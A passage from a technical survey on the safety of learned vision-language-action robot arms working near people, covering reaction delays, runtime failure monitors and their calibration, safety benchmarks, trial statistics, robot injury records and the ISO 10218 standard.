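All these layers can respond faster than the policy, which may not process a new image until the robot has finished its current actions. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting delay. Let T_c be the time needed to compute a chunk of actions and T_e the time the robot spends executing it before switching to the next. If the robot stops to wait for each computation, it reacts to an event within T_c to 2T_c + T_e. If it computes while moving, the range is T_c to T_c + T_e. The event can happen at any point in the cycle, so the average reaction time is the midpoint of each range.

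A robot that carries out all 50 actions of a chunk at 30 per second, then waits 80 milliseconds for the next chunk, can take 1.83 seconds to react. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.9 metres in that time. Lu and colleagues put π0.5's average reaction time at 130 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and 470 milliseconds on a cheaper one, if the robot computes its next actions while moving and uses the shortest workable cycle.

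Computing while moving saves only half of T_c on average, so further gains must come from faster computation or shorter cycles. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) predicts 32 actions but starts a new computation every five actions. Policies like π0.5 refine a whole chunk of actions from random noise in about ten passes. Lu and colleagues shorten the wait for the first action by finishing it after one pass and sending it to the robot while their method refines the rest. This cut the average reaction time on the cheaper card from 470 to 372 milliseconds.

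*VLASH* (2025) predicts where the arm will be when the new action chunk starts, so that the chunk fits that position. It corrects for the robot's movement during the computation but not for a person's. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that uses the latest observation to adjust the running chunk at every control step.

Shorter cycles do not always help. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on a real arm picking cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of the policy barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk, so when it replanned too often it kept repeating the slow start. It did best with 15 actions per cycle, while a version with less training did best with five. With ten actions per cycle, policies that computed their next actions while the arm was moving succeeded in 60 to 75% of trials,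 against 20% for those that waited for the movement to finish. Methods that joined chunks smoothly did at least as well as the one that only delivered actions sooner.

Li and colleagues also tried replanning whenever the policy was uncertain, but this never beat replanning on the best fixed cycle. A policy can be confident about its next actions just as an object, or a hand, is about to move. A change in the scene is a better trigger, and *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes starting a new computation when one occurs. Near people, the safety filter could trigger replanning, since it already detects when someone is too close.

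The belt moved at no more than 5 centimetres per second, and none of these policies had learned to avoid people, so a faster cycle alone does not ensure that the arm will move away from a hand. Cycle speed does matter after a stop because, as Agarwal notes, the policy does not observe the filter's corrections until its next chunk. If the old targets keep advancing while the filter holds the arm back, the arm may lunge towards them once the hand withdraws, or press with the full stretch of the controller's virtual spring if the hand is trapped. The controller should therefore reset its target to the arm's actual position as soon as a protective stop begins, discard the rest of the chunk, and restart only from a fresh image.

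## Detecting that the policy is failing while it runs

A runtime monitor is meant to catch errors that distance sensors and collision detection do not reveal, such as when the policy has picked up the wrong cup or is about to let go of a cup that is half over the table edge. While the policy runs, the monitor turns some signal into a score for how likely failure is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, try something else or call for help.

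### Where the signal comes from

When a VLA computes an action, its last layers produce a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise the images and the instruction. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these features drift towards the same region in failed runs, whatever the task. In one simulated run they stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot. A small network g turns the features e into a score

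s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over every step τ up to t

where σ squeezes each output to between 0 and 1. The score can only rise, and it rises faster while the features resemble failure. Training pushes it up in failed runs and down in successful ones, so people only have to label whole runs. On simulated tasks that the monitor had not been trained on, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

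Another sign of failure is that overlapping action chunks contain different plans for the same moments. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the two planned gripper paths and divides it by how far the gripper is about to move, because a centimetre of difference matters more in a slow, precise motion. Policies also change plans in successful runs, so the score is smoothed, with each new score made up of 90% the previous score and 10% the latest disagreement. After a sudden, lasting disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven chunks to move halfway to its new level. That is about two seconds if a chunk arrives every 0.3 seconds, which is longer than a dropped mug takes to reach the floor.

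The monitor therefore also checks how unusual the features are, using

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the current feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features over the policy's training data. Either signal can raise the alarm, and neither needs recordings of failures.

Disagreement detects failure only if the policy becomes erratic when it fails. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a detector using only signs of inconsistent, frozen or violent movement. On new tasks, it ranked failing moments above normal ones 73% of the time for π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that tends to swing about when it fails. It did so only 31% of the time for π0, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, which looks very consistent.

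A monitor can also use camera images without the policy's features. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate vision model on successful and failed runs. The model takes about 10 milliseconds per image. General vision-language models can also judge the scene, but they are slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its feature-based monitor was more accurate than one such model and over 2,000 times faster.

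All these signals describe the present. Liu and colleagues add a network that takes the current image and the proposed action chunk, predicts the features of the image that will follow, and scores those features. To check that the network uses the actions, they replaced the proposed chunk with one from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs not flagged) fell from 76% to 67%.

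### Setting the threshold

Scores change during a normal run, so a fixed threshold may be too strict at one stage and too lax at another. *SAFE* uses functional conformal prediction, which gives each moment its own threshold:

1. Engineers record successful runs that the monitor was not trained on, and compute the score at every moment.
2. At each moment t they calculate the average score μ_t and a width w_t that reflects how much the scores vary.
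3. For each run i they find the largest excess over the average, measured in widths: M_i = max over t of (s_i,t − μ_t)/w_t.
4. They sort the n values of M_i and call the k-th smallest q. Here k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and α is the false-alarm rate they will accept.
5. The threshold is δ_t = μ_t + q w_t, and the alarm sounds the first time the score exceeds it.

Suppose there are 99 successful runs and α is 10%, so q is the 90th smallest value. A new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding q. For this to hold exactly, the averages and widths must come from runs outside the ranking. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had only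 12 to 14 per experiment on a real arm, so it could not set a target below about 7%.

The guarantee covers false alarms but does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, which could be misread to mean that 95% of alarms are real when α is 5%.

The ranking argument also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any recorded one without changing the statistics. Moving the robot to a new café breaks this assumption, and so does giving it a glass cup if all the recorded cups were china. A guest can also break it by triggering a protective stop. If the stop holds the arm for five seconds, the monitor compares the score for reaching with the threshold for placing, unless the recorded runs included such stops. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because their runs vary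 so much in length.

Tests show the loss of the guarantee. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated a conformal threshold in 14 simulated experiments. On new tasks, the threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of the experiments. Even on familiar tasks, it did so in only 57 to 71%, partly because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so a threshold calibrated on one particular set can miss the target.

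They prefer a method called Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs support two targets at once: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught before they happen. In 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the target, no threshold passed. When one did, both targets always held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86% of cases. An integrator is much better off learning before deployment that the data cannot support a threshold than installing one that fails. The real arm had too few runs to use the method.

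Another approach is to calibrate on conditions closer to the new site's. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, reran their policies with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions, and used those runs for both training and calibration. They state that this does not restore the formal guarantee. They did not add people, but an integrator could use the same method with sleeves, handbags and seated colleagues in view.

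### How well the monitors work

| Monitor | Signal | Failures needed for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Policy features | Whole runs | 78% correct ranking of runs, new simulated tasks |
| Ma and colleagues | Policy features | Whole runs, some with the start of failure marked | 91% correct ranking of moments with π0, at best 67% with OpenVLA, new simulated tasks |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Policy features | Whole runs, including altered scenes | F1 of 0.54 with π0 and 0.81 with π0-FAST, real arm |
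| Seligmann and colleagues | Unusual features, chunk disagreement | None | Precision-recall area of 0.63 to 1.00, six real tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Cameras, predicted effect of the next actions | Whole runs | Balanced accuracy of 71 to 90%, three real tasks |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Policy features | Time and type of each failure | Early-detection score of 47.6 on familiar and 25.8 on new real tasks |

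These results use different measures, so the table does not rank the monitors.

*SAFE* treats every moment of a failed run as failing, including the opening seconds when the arm is working normally. Ma and colleagues improve on it by having people mark when failures begin. To save labour, people marked only 15% of the runs from the three training tasks, chosen because the monitor was least certain about them. With π0, this raised how often the monitor ranked moments correctly on new tasks from 77% to 91%. It did not help with OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping chunks. Park and colleagues avoid this labelling altogether by training on the moment when the score jumps most.

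The gain may not carry over to other tests. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt Ma and colleagues' monitor from its description, since the code was not public, and tried it on 218 simulated tasks. It gave fewer early warnings than *SAFE* did.

Rajaprakash and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. On the real arm with π0, their changes raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. But most of those runs failed, so flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, their monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. Their monitor improves on *SAFE*, but these results are weak evidence that either monitor is ready to use.

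Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor with two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy. They scored it on how precise its alarms are as it catches more failures, where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA but from 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5, so a monitor that works well on one policy needs testing again on the next. The monitor lengthened the policy's computation by only 1 to 2%, so it barely adds to the reaction delay. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, an older method that compares many sampled action chunks took 224 milliseconds, compared with 67 for π0.5 alone.

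Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong, so that it would learn warning signs instead of consequences. They scored it by the share of failures it caught by the time they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20. In 399 runs of eight tasks on a real arm, it scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on a task left out of training, barely better than chance. *SAFE* scored about the same on the left-out task, at 25.1.

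The same monitor classifies failures by type, such as a bad grasp, the wrong object or no progress. This could help the robot choose a response, since picking up the wrong object and dropping one need different responses. The monitor was nearly three times as accurate as always choosing the most common type on familiar real tasks, but only 8% better on new ones, with each type counted equally.

### When failures are rare

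Most of these tests contain many failures. A policy good enough for a café should fail rarely, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose it fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs. It catches 45 failures and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 good runs, so it raises 140 alarms, of which 45 are real. In general,

P(failure | alarm) = pc/(pc + (1 − p)f)

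where p is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate. Here this gives 32%. If the policy improves until only 5 runs in 1,000 fail, about 4% of alarms are real. The monitor is as good as before, but staff who find nothing wrong 24 times out of 25 will probably stop looking.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to guarantee a minimum share of alarms that are real, which ranges from 58% to 71% depending on the target. About 58% of the simulated runs behind that guarantee failed. If only 5% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, even the highest minimum, 71%, would drop to about 9%.

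### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by saving the complete state of a run at every new action chunk. They restarted runs from these states 128,340 times and compared a scripted recovery with letting the policy continue. In the script, the arm freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if it had been closing, and backs away before the policy resumes.

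OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, failed in 66 runs. In 14 of them, there was a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With a scripted recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor that detects lack of progress raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average. For a deliberately weakened version of the policy, continuing could have recovered 50 of 51 failures, while the script could have recovered only 43.

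They also asked whether stopping and starting again saves anything. The highest false-alarm rate at which it does is

f* = p/(1 − p) × cS/L

where S is the cost saved by stopping a failed run early and L is the cost of stopping a good one. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful run at 0.1. For the progress monitor, p was 13.7%, c was 88%, S was 0.09 and L was 1.24, so f* was 1.0%. The actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%. A monitor that caught every failure instantly could afford only about 3%, and their version of *SAFE*, set to 5%, wrongly flagged 26.5% of good runs. On the two strong policies, no monitor clearly beat never intervening. On a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, the *SAFE* version did save a little.

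Standard accuracy scores had not shown this because every failed run in these simulations hit the time limit. A monitor that only counted elapsed steps could therefore separate failed from successful runs perfectly once they were over.

The calculation counts only time and resets, which is reasonable for a simulated block but not for a cup of tea above someone's lap. Suppose each failure also does damage equivalent to one reset, and an instant alarm prevents that damage. By the same reasoning, the acceptable false-alarm rate for a perfect monitor rises from about 3% to 14%. If the damage is equivalent to ten resets, the rate exceeds 50%. Near people, frequent false alarms can be worth accepting, provided that the alarm comes before the harm and the response is harmless. Slowing down is usually harmless, but a hard stop can spill the tea, and the scripted recovery could lower the gripper onto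 a guest's hand and let go of the cup.

### Why a task monitor can miss harm to a person

Ma and colleagues label a moment as failing when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress towards its task. An arm that strikes a guest's wrist but still clears the cup makes progress throughout. *SAFE* would label the whole run a success and train the score to stay low, even at the moment of contact. The alarm threshold is also calibrated on successful runs, so if the arm bumped people in some of them, calibration raises the threshold to keep such runs from setting off the alarm.

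Podolinsky and colleagues' ten failure types do not include contact with a person. They include knocking over an object, but a robot bumping into a guest would at best count as "other", and only if the task also failed.

The policy's features may not help much either, because demonstrations recorded at an empty bench do little to teach it to represent people. A check for unusual features might raise an alarm whenever someone sits down, which would soon make it useless. If the integrator adds recordings with seated guests to stop those alarms, the check may also miss a guest in the arm's path.

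Even a better-trained monitor would be limited by how often it gets new data. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor takes about a tenth of a millisecond to run on a graphics card, but it gets new features only when the policy runs, which is every 400 milliseconds in the main simulations. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 40 centimetres between policy runs.

To build a monitor that detects harm, an integrator has to record contact force and distance to people in every run, label runs that complete the task unsafely as failures, and calibrate only on runs that were both successful and safe. Examples of harm would have to come from simulation or from dummies at the table, and nobody has yet shown that a monitor trained on dummies can detect danger to people.

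### Relying on a monitor for safety

The best reason to use a monitor is that it can detect errors that force and distance limits don't cover. A cup can slip out of a poor grasp without the arm exceeding a speed limit, and an arm that has picked up a knife instead of a spoon may still keep the correct distance from everyone. A monitor that catches even half of these errors in time would reduce injuries.

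The argument against relying on a failure monitor is that its misses are frequent and hard to bound. If each run lasts a minute, the monitor that misses 5 failures in 1,000 runs misses one every 3.3 hours. Even if only one in a thousand of those misses endangered someone, there would be about 300 dangerous misses per million hours. Even Thumm and colleagues' separation system, at roughly one per million hours, could not be certified alone. The standards set how reliable a safety function must be, and no monitor described here has been shown to come close to that level.

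A monitor's misses are also likely to coincide with the policy's own errors. A monitor that uses the policy's features shares its cameras and network, so glare that hides a glass from the policy probably hides it from the monitor too. Liu and colleagues' vision model is separate from the policy but uses the same images. Seligmann and colleagues say that their monitor can miss failures in which the policy behaves consistently, such as confidently ignoring an instruction, and that safety around humans cannot depend solely on its predictions.

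A monitor is worth adding to the speed limits, force limits and protective stops, all of which must work without it. Its alarm can slow the arm, keep the gripper closed or call a staff member to the table. The absence of an alarm should never allow the arm to move faster or closer to people, because it is weak evidence that the run is going well and almost no evidence that the people nearby are safe.

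## Measuring safety in trials and simulation before deployment

Before customers sit down at the table, an integrator has to estimate how much risk remains with speed limits, filters and monitors in place. Simulation allows thousands of runs without injuring anyone, but simulated people and forces are only approximations. Tests on a real arm avoid that problem, but a few dozen are too few to reveal rare accidents.

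### Policies among simulated people

*HARP-Bench* places animated people beside a simulated arm. Their movements come from recordings of real people, and the software triggers them while the policy is running. The 37 tasks cover four kinds of human activity:

- **Cueing (7 tasks):** The person's behaviour shows the robot what to do, for example by holding out an object.
- **Contribution (10 tasks):** The person does part of the job, and the robot has to do only the rest.
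- **Interruption (10 tasks):** The person picks up, inspects or blocks an object that the robot needs.
- **Co-presence (10 tasks):** The person does unrelated work nearby, and the robot has to finish its task without touching them.

The learned policies trained on 300 scripted demonstrations of each task. Each policy then attempted every task 100 times, for a total of 3,700 episodes. The software calculated the distance between the robot and the person's body throughout, and any episode with contact counted as a failure.

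| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest distance | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert program with full information | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert program without information about the person | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
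| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

The expert with full information shows that the tasks can be done without touching anyone. Among the learned policies, π0 succeeded most often but collided twice as often as ACT. That gap is too large to be due to chance over 3,700 episodes, although the benchmark did not measure variation between training runs.

ACT failed in 90% of episodes, and an arm that gets stuck early may spend less time near people. Its low collision rate therefore does not show that it avoids them. The expert without information about the person handles objects well but collided more often than any learned policy. Policies that get better at their tasks without learning about people might therefore collide more.

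*HARP-Bench* attributes 60 to 66% of the learned policies' failures to problems with handling objects or recovering from changes, and 22 to 27% to collisions. The collision figure does not fit ACT's results over all tasks, because ACT collided in 10.2% of episodes, which can account for at most 11% of its failures. The breakdown may cover only some of the policies or episodes.

People also make the tasks much harder. When ACT was trained separately on each task using demonstrations without people, it succeeded in 42% of episodes without people but only 10% of episodes with them. Training on demonstrations with people raised its success rate in episodes with people to 15%.

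The animated people follow scripts, so they do not dodge the arm or adapt to it as guests would. The 10-centimetre threshold is the developers' convention and does not depend on speed. In the earlier separation example, the arm had to stand still whenever a person was within 49 centimetres, but in *HARP-Bench* an arm moving quickly towards someone 12 centimetres away does not count as a violation. The collision count also does not include force, so brushing a sleeve counts the same as hitting a face.

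### What other benchmarks count as a violation

*SafeVLA-Bench* scores 24 policies on existing simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. It applies only the limits that make sense for each task, so the robot may tilt a bottle when it has to slide it into a wine rack. *OopsieVerse* (2026) tracks damage by giving each object a health score out of 100. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks beside a simulated person, who shifts position during some of them. Luo and colleagues describe SafeManip, which checks whether a run breaks rules such as releasing an object safely or keeping contents in their container.

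| Benchmark | What counts as a violation | What could come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| *HARP-Bench* | Contact with a person, or a distance below 10 cm | People |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* | Contact above 200 N, another object moved more than 5 mm, a held object tilted more than 15° or slipping 2 cm, joint torque above 87 N·m, or the arm touching itself | Objects, furniture and the robot |
| *OopsieVerse* | Damage from impact, heat or liquid that leaves an object's health at 95 or below | Objects |
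| SafeManip | A broken rule about release, contamination, containment or operating a mechanism | Objects and their contents |
| *LIBERO-Safety* | Unsafe grasps, collisions, or carrying out an unsafe instruction | A simulated person and objects |

The same run can therefore count as safe in one benchmark and unsafe in another. *SafeVLA-Bench* uses a 200-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066 as a rough stand-in, but this limit is higher than the quasi-static limit for every body region except the back, shoulders, thighs and knees. The stiffness experiments described earlier stopped runs at 30 newtons. The 15° tilt limit is also a stand-in and is slightly too lenient for the example cup of tea.

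*SafeVLA-Bench* also measures how far a run exceeds each limit. If x is the measured value, τ the limit and s a value the developers consider severe, the severity of a violation is

d = min(1, (x − τ)/(s − τ))

For force, s is 400 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 250 newtons scores 0.25, and anything above 400 scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation. Severity scores can reverse a ranking based on violation counts. Of the nine policies, π0 had the fewest successful runs with a violation on the kitchen tasks (12.3% of all runs) but the highest average severity.

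Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of the table tasks, but each violated a limit in 18 to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, at 81.9%, and violated a limit in half of its runs. The task or the limit, rather than the policy, may have caused some of these violations. Every policy violated a limit in every successful run when moving an object from a drawer to the counter.

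The scores can also help with training. The researchers paired safe and unsafe successful runs that started from the same scene, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe ones. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. This training teaches a policy to stay within the benchmark's limits, which do not include distance from a person.

There is little evidence on how newer policies behave around people. The policies in *HARP-Bench* date from 2025 or earlier. *SafeVLA-Bench* covers newer ones, such as π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, but its scenes contain no people. *HARP-Bench*'s code is public, so a developer could use it to measure a newer policy's collision rate before putting the policy near anyone.

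### How much a few trials can prove

The best policy in *Fetch My Beer* succeeded in 22 of 30 real trials, or 73%. Another 30 trials would probably give a different figure, so researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a common formula, the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

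where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 22 successes in 30, the interval runs from 56% to 86%. A more cautious method, called exact, gives 54% to 88%. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

Harm needs a slightly different calculation because, ideally, it never occurs in the trials. If each run causes harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

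(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30 harmless runs, the true rate of harmful events could still be almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless runs, or 500 hours if each run lasts a minute. If one harmful event occurs during testing, the required total rises to about 47,000 runs. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, an arm that makes 200 trips a day would harm someone about every 50 days, and standards require much lower failure rates for safety functions.

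The count also applies only to the system used in the trials. *Physical AI* points out that even a new control rate or a different number of past images in the policy's input changes the system under test. Retraining the policy therefore requires new trials, but a worst-case test of fixed limits outside the policy remains valid.

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy. By the same calculation, distinguishing a 1% rate of harm from a 2% rate requires about 2,300 trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty for a single task at about 30 percentage points either way with 10 episodes, and 10 points with 100. In one *HARP-Bench* task, putting food in a skillet beside a person, π0 succeeded in 56% of episodes and ACT in 49%, a difference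 that could easily be due to chance.

Scoring each trial on a scale gives more information than recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with continuous ones. Researchers can reduce the number of trials further by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is clear. They need a test designed for this, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), because repeatedly checking with an ordinary test produces too many false findings. For safety, an integrator could record the peak force and closest distance in every run. But it is hard to estimate the rare worst case from typical peak forces, so these measurements are more useful for comparing policies than for proving that one is safe.

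All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Thirty runs with the same cup, table and volunteer may provide much less evidence than 30 independent trials. The survey also recommends writing down the success criteria beforehand, alternating between policies without telling the scorer which is running, and choosing a scorer who didn't write the criteria. Otherwise a tester who expects an arm to be safe may dismiss a light bump as harmless.

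### Hard cases and near misses

An integrator can reduce the number of trials needed by deliberately testing the most dangerous situations. Suppose a guest reaches across the arm's path on 1% of trips. If the arm causes no harm in 300 trials with a dummy hand reaching across its path, it probably causes harm in fewer than 1% of such reaches. These reaches then probably add less than 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the rate of harm per trip. Establishing the same limit with ordinary trips would take 30,000 trials without harm.

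The shortcut works only if the 1% estimate is right and the dummy hand moves as guests' hands do. If guests actually reach across on 5% of trips, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. The result also leaves out harm in situations nobody thought to test, such as a child crawling under the table.

Harm is also more frequent in hard cases than in ordinary use, so the raw figures can make a policy look worse than it would be in a café. In *HARP-Bench*, for example, some interruptions begin when the gripper reaches a critical point in the task. The collision rates of 10 to 21% therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of events, and an integrator would have to weight them by how often each event occurs at the real site.

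Near misses occur more often than injuries, so they can reveal a problem sooner, but the *HARP-Bench* results show that they do not reliably predict collisions. Diffusion Policy and the expert without information about the person spent almost the same share of time within 10 centimetres of someone (9.5% and 9.4%), but collided in 17.4% and 29.9% of episodes respectively. The expert with full information never collided, yet it still spent 5.7% of its time that close, probably because some tasks, such as handing over an object, require the arm to come near the person.

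A better near-miss count would account for speed, for example by recording each moment when the arm was moving too fast to stop in time. Römer and colleagues used a similar measure to test their braking filter. Integrators should also record whether a near miss ended because the arm reacted or because the person moved away. If the person prevented most of the contacts, the results depend on how alert the volunteers were, and guests who are talking may be much less alert.

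### From simulation to a real arm

Simulated forces are least reliable for short impacts. *SafeVLA-Bench* explains that its simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out brief, high peaks, so their reported size depends partly on the software. Forces therefore still need to be measured with an instrument before an arm works near people.

Successful runs also seem to break safety limits on real hardware. In a small test with a real SO-101 arm, *SafeVLA-Bench* found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs, judged from video and for only two of its eight kinds of limit. The test confirms that such runs happen but gives only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% interval of 6% to 34%.

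*HARP-Bench* also tested policies from simulation on a real xArm that had to empty a bin, with 30 trials per condition. ACT succeeded in 40% of trials without a person. When a person did part of the job, it succeeded in 13% of trials after training without people and 33% after training with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When a person interrupted, neither version succeeded. The real trials left out co-presence because the setup could not measure the distance between person and robot precisely, so they provide no evidence on the measures that matter most for safety.

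Real and simulated runs can also support each other. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) works towards confidence intervals that hold for the real robot however few real trials there are. A simple way to combine the two kinds of test is to run some scenes both in reality and in simulation, and use the difference as a correction:

estimated rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

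Suppose the arm touches a person in 4.5% of 10,000 simulated runs. The integrator then repeats 400 of the scenes on the real arm with a dummy and counts 20 contacts, compared with 18 in the simulations of those scenes. Adding the difference to the simulated rate gives an estimate of 4.5% + 2/400, or 5.0%. If 16 scenes had contact both in simulation and on the real arm, the uncertainty is about ±1.3 percentage points, compared with ±2.1 from the real trials alone. If only 3 did, it is ±2.8 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone. A simulator can therefore predict the right overall rate and still be of little use if it predicts contacts in the wrong scenes.

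### What injury records show

Injury records cover far more hours of work than any trial, but almost all concern conventional industrial robots. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,076 claims. About 28% of the injuries came from being struck by an object or equipment and 13% from being caught or compressed. Another 21% were overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, which no force limit on the robot would prevent. In 85% of the claims, the worker missed no more than seven days of work.

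Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but this is weak evidence that arms sharing a workspace with people are especially dangerous. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each accident, and in 55% of cases they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. The collaborative category included assembly, material handling and welding, and the data begin 15 years before ISO published its contact limits, so many of these robots were probably conventional machines without force limiting.

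Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. They also describe the total as an undercount, since many large employers insure themselves and some workers never file a claim.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

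Many people get hurt by robots while fixing a problem. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who entered a robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor, then had a colleague restart the robots to check the repair. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the arm pushed the worker's head onto a fixture. Learned policies may make these interventions more common because they fail often, and someone has to reach in to pick up a dropped cup or reset the arm. Trials should therefore include clearing up and restarting after a failure, which the benchmarks here do not test.

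There are no known reports of a robot arm injuring someone while running a learned manipulation policy. This absence is weak evidence of safety because few such arms have worked near the public, and accident reports rarely describe the control software. The Ohio data also end in 2020, before vision-language-action models (VLAs) existed.

The closest case involves a humanoid robot that was not handling objects. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes February 2026 footage of a Unitree G1 that fell during a show in China and kicked a man who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot maker, blamed a policy trained by trial and error to get up by any means. If he is right, a learned policy caused the injury, but nobody appears to have confirmed this.

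Other humanoids have injured spectators, though not necessarily because of a learned policy. In November 2025, one kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a museum in Xiangyang, China, knocking out four of her teeth. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) classifies this as an AI incident, but China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙* (2026) reports that the museum said the operator misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly. The magazine also describes a boy kicked in the abdomen in Urumqi and an older person knocked down in Chengdu, both at shows without a physical barrier. A barrier would probably have prevented these injuries whatever software the robots ran.

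Injury records usually omit near misses. Landymore also recounts a whistleblower's claim that a robot at Figure malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and gashing the steel door. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number. Reports involving a learned arm would also need the policy version and a recording of its last commands, because the same model of robot can behave quite differently after an update.

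## Standards, law and assurance in shared workplaces

The standards for industrial robots require the integrator to identify the ways an installation could injure someone and to control each of them with measures that engineers can test without relying on the learned policy. The standards do not depend on proof that the policy will hardly ever hurt anyone, because trials and injury records cannot provide it.

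### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and the 2025 edition is its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot and mostly concerns manufacturers, while Part 2 covers what an integrator does with it. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in 2011. The required functions include limits on speed and on how far each axis may travel.

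Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for low-force arms, with a limit of 50 newtons, so an arm that can push a car charger into its socket with 160 newtons belongs in Class II. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the class determines how reliable the safety functions have to be, and manufacturers use a test in the standard to find a Class I arm's maximum force. The Class I rating describes only the bare arm, so a fork in the gripper could still hurt someone.

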